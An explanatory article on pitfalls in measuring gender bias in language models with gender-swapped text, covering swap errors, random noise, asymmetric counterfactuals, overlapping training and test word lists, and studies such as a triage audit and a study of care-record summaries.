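A difference in score between the male and female versions of a text can reflect the effect of gender or swapping errors such as "his teacher was proud of his". Errors usually lower the score whichever way the swap goes, so they distort the result most when the originals are mostly about one gender. Suppose that a model is unbiased and that each swap lowers the score by one point. If 80% of the originals are about men, the male version scores one point higher in 80% of the pairs and one point lower in 20%, so men appear to have an average advantage of 0.6 points. With equal numbers of originals about men and women, the errors would cancel out, provided they lowered the score equally in both directions.

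Researchers can have people check the swaps, or they can avoid swapping. *Harsher on Male?* (2026), a study of how language models judge misconduct, starts from gender-neutral scenarios. Experts remove those with unnatural wording or hints of gender, and then a program adds "I am a woman" or "I am a man". Neither version is a rewrite of the other, so neither should be clumsier. In the scenarios about couples, however, the partner's gender changes along with the narrator's.

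Chance is a separate problem, because many language models can give different answers to the same text. Random differences cancel out in a signed average but not in an average of sizes. If the differences are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of *σ*, their average size is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

A model with no bias at all can therefore get a high score.

In the emergency triage audit *EQUITRIAGE*, five models rated the urgency of cases from a Boston hospital, once with a female patient and once with a male one. The first column of the table gives the percentage of pairs with different ratings. The second gives the ratio of pairs in which the woman's case was rated less urgent to pairs in which the man's was. For the last column, the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender and changed the pronouns to "they".

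| Model | Ratings differ | Woman less urgent, per man | Ratings differ, identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

The researchers attributed rates below 5% to chance and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They had tested for chance variation by giving Gemini the same 500 cases twice, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs of ratings differed. They didn't test the other models this way.

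The last column suggests that those models are much less consistent. Without the identifying details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any differences in their ratings are presumably random. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, ratings differed about as often without gender as with it, or more often, so their rates in the first column are poor evidence of gender bias.

The direction of the differences is better evidence of bias. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 fell to 1.00, the value expected by chance, when the identifying details were removed. The original imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman's case less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. A signed measure can therefore reveal bias that random changes obscure in an unsigned one, so both are worth reporting.

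The pairs also revealed a bias that comparing groups would not have shown. DeepSeek put similar shares of women and men in the two most urgent categories, with a difference of 2.4 percentage points, well within the study's limit of 5.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that answer surveys as if they were people, reports the level of noise next to its results. It changes one detail of an imaginary respondent, such as gender, and divides the average change in the answers by the standard deviation of the changes. With *n* respondents and nothing but noise, this effect size would typically be about

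$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For 100 respondents, that is 0.08. Repeated runs gave about 0.09, so an effect of 0.1 would mean little.

### Answers that should change

A difference between a model's answers to the two versions isn't always a fault. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares the effect of changing a respondent's gender on a model's survey answers with the difference between the answers of real men and women who took the survey. A model that imitated people well would reproduce that difference.

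Swapping an identity term can change how toxic a comment is. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs to be rarer among comments that human raters had labelled harmless, so they focused their test on those comments.

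Training a model to ignore every difference between versions of a comment can make it miss toxic comments. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier with a strong penalty for scoring the versions differently. It missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 to be asymmetric.

The benchmark *GKnow* tests separately for stereotypes and for "factual gender", which is mostly lexical gender. A model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is following a stereotype, but "she" is the correct continuation of "The sister is nice, isn't". Changing "sister" to "brother" should change the answer, and a model that no longer responds to that change has lost some of its ability to use English correctly. The benchmark also counts first names as factual gender, though its makers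 acknowledge that this can be wrong.

They used it to test a proposed fix that switches off the neurons (small units inside a model) that contribute most to stereotyped answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with StereoSet for comparison.

| Neurons switched off | Stereotyped answers | Correct answers on factual gender | Stereotyped answers on StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 100% | 65.4% |
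| 10 | 77.5% | 98.9% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 52.5% | 89.6% | 60.6% |

Switching off 50 neurons improved the model's results on stereotype tests, but factual prompts showed that it also began to make mistakes about words like "sister". Although this method doesn't involve swapped text, testing with factual prompts would also suit CDA, which gives a model sentences like "he gave birth".

*GKnow* also warns that the wording of a question can change a model's answer. When asked what gender "(men or women)" doctors usually are, the model Olmo gave "male" the highest probability, but when the question said "(women or men)", it gave "women" the highest probability. A tester who used only one order could conclude that the model associates doctors with either gender, depending on the order chosen.

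### The same list in training and testing

Lu and colleagues' bias score uses the same swap as their naive training text, so they expected that training to neutralise it completely. A model that fitted the balanced text perfectly would give every text and its swapped version the same score:

$$s(x) = s(c(x)) \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \text{so } B(D) = 0$$

The method therefore guaranteed part of the 85% fall in their language model's score, and it gives no information about words outside the list, such as first names.

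Garg and colleagues measured how well the benefit extends to terms outside the list. They trained classifiers using 35 of their 50 words and phrases for social groups and kept the other 15 for testing. The table shows the average gap between the scores for two versions of a harmless comment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment | Words used in training | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
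| Adding altered copies, as in CDA | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Replacing every listed word with one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Strong penalty for different scores | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The placeholder removed the gap for words on the list and barely changed it for the others. The penalty reduced the gap by 99% for listed words and by 16% for the rest. Both methods may generalize better to unlisted words when the words are gendered, since "uncle" and "he" have more in common than the names of two religions do. But Webster and colleagues also found only a small benefit for first names they left out of their swap.

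Testing therefore needs at least a separate word list. A stronger check is to use unswapped text, as in *Towards Fairer NLP Models* (Sobhani and Delany, 2024), which takes its test sentences from the dataset that the classifier was meant for. A program looks for patterns such as "my mother" or "he thinks" and labels each text as being about a man or a woman. On six datasets with known genders, between 82% and 99.6% of its labels were right. It doesn't recognise names, so it labelled only half of a collection of conversations in which names are common.

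For each class *c*, such as "offensive" or "harmless", they compare how often the classifier correctly recognises texts about women and texts about men:

$$\text{gap}(c) = \text{TPR}_{c,\,\text{female}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\,\text{male}}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts in a class that the classifier correctly assigns to that class. In tests, BERT classifiers for offensive language wrongly flagged harmless texts about women more often than those about men. The table gives the difference in percentage points. "Selective CDA" adds gender-swapped copies only of texts that the program has labelled as male or female.

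| Dataset | No treatment | CDA | Selective CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 8.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Tweets (Davidson and others) | 8.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Posts from several sites | 10.9 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

CDA helped on all three datasets, and the classifiers remained about as accurate as before. This result is more convincing than a lower score on swapped sentences because people wrote and labelled the test texts. It is less clear which of the two versions of CDA is better, since the figures are averages over only three random splits of the data. The same program also selected the test texts and the texts to copy in selective CDA, so the two selections aren't fully independent.

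Real text is also a fairer test of accuracy. On the first dataset, the classifier labeled 82.7% of real texts correctly, but only 68.6% of sentences made from templates. But real texts about men and women differ in subject as well as gender. A harmless tweet about women may discuss sexism, for example, and so contain words common in offensive tweets. Swapped pairs rule out such differences in subject, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

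### Advice and summaries

Most people use language models to write text, which is harder to compare than a score or a yes-or-no answer. Demir and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to treat matched prompts alike, then tested it on questions with fixed answers and on free text. One of their methods, which made the model choose similar next words for both versions of a prompt, did well on the fixed-answer questions but much worse on free text, where the model inserted comments about gender or race into otherwise similar replies.

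For the free text, Demir and colleagues had three other language models judge whether the advice, the tone and the assumptions about the person's abilities would stay the same if the gender or race changed. These judgements don't depend on the word list that the team used in some of its training methods, so the same list doesn't shape both training and testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a second model rates highly, produced the worst results. The new methods slowed the growth of bias during this training but didn't prevent it.

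The reward model that scores the answers can be biased too. Demir and colleagues found that theirs rated identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman. To compare answers fairly, they swapped the gendered words in the answer to the man prompt and rated both answers as replies to the woman prompt, then did the reverse.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) checked for the same problem before testing any summaries. Rickman ran three sentiment analysis programs on the original records and their gender-swapped versions, and dropped one because it rated otherwise identical texts differently by gender.

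The records were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, from a London local authority. Rickman removed texts that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then swapped the gender. A program discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, leaving 617 pairs. This check catches words that Llama 3 added or dropped, but it ignores gendered words and so could miss an unswapped "her". Draelos found that language models also sometimes changed names inconsistently.

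Four models then summarised both versions of each record. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between the male and female versions in sentiment, topics or words. BART and T5, both from 2019, showed some differences, and Google's Gemma, released in 2024, showed the most.

| Uses in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
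| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in style. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while the man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". Other differences affected the content. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

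Gemma's summaries of men and women differed because the women's left out health problems, not because the men's added false ones. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the record. A single bias score would have shown that the summaries differed, but not that the difference came from omissions.

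Llama 3's clean result should be treated with more caution because Llama 3 also wrote the swapped records. Repeating the test with swaps written by people or another model would show whether this affected the result. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia, so a good result on one kind of text may not hold for another.

The council allocates care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could lead to less help for her. Rickman measured the summaries, not the decisions care workers would make after reading them.
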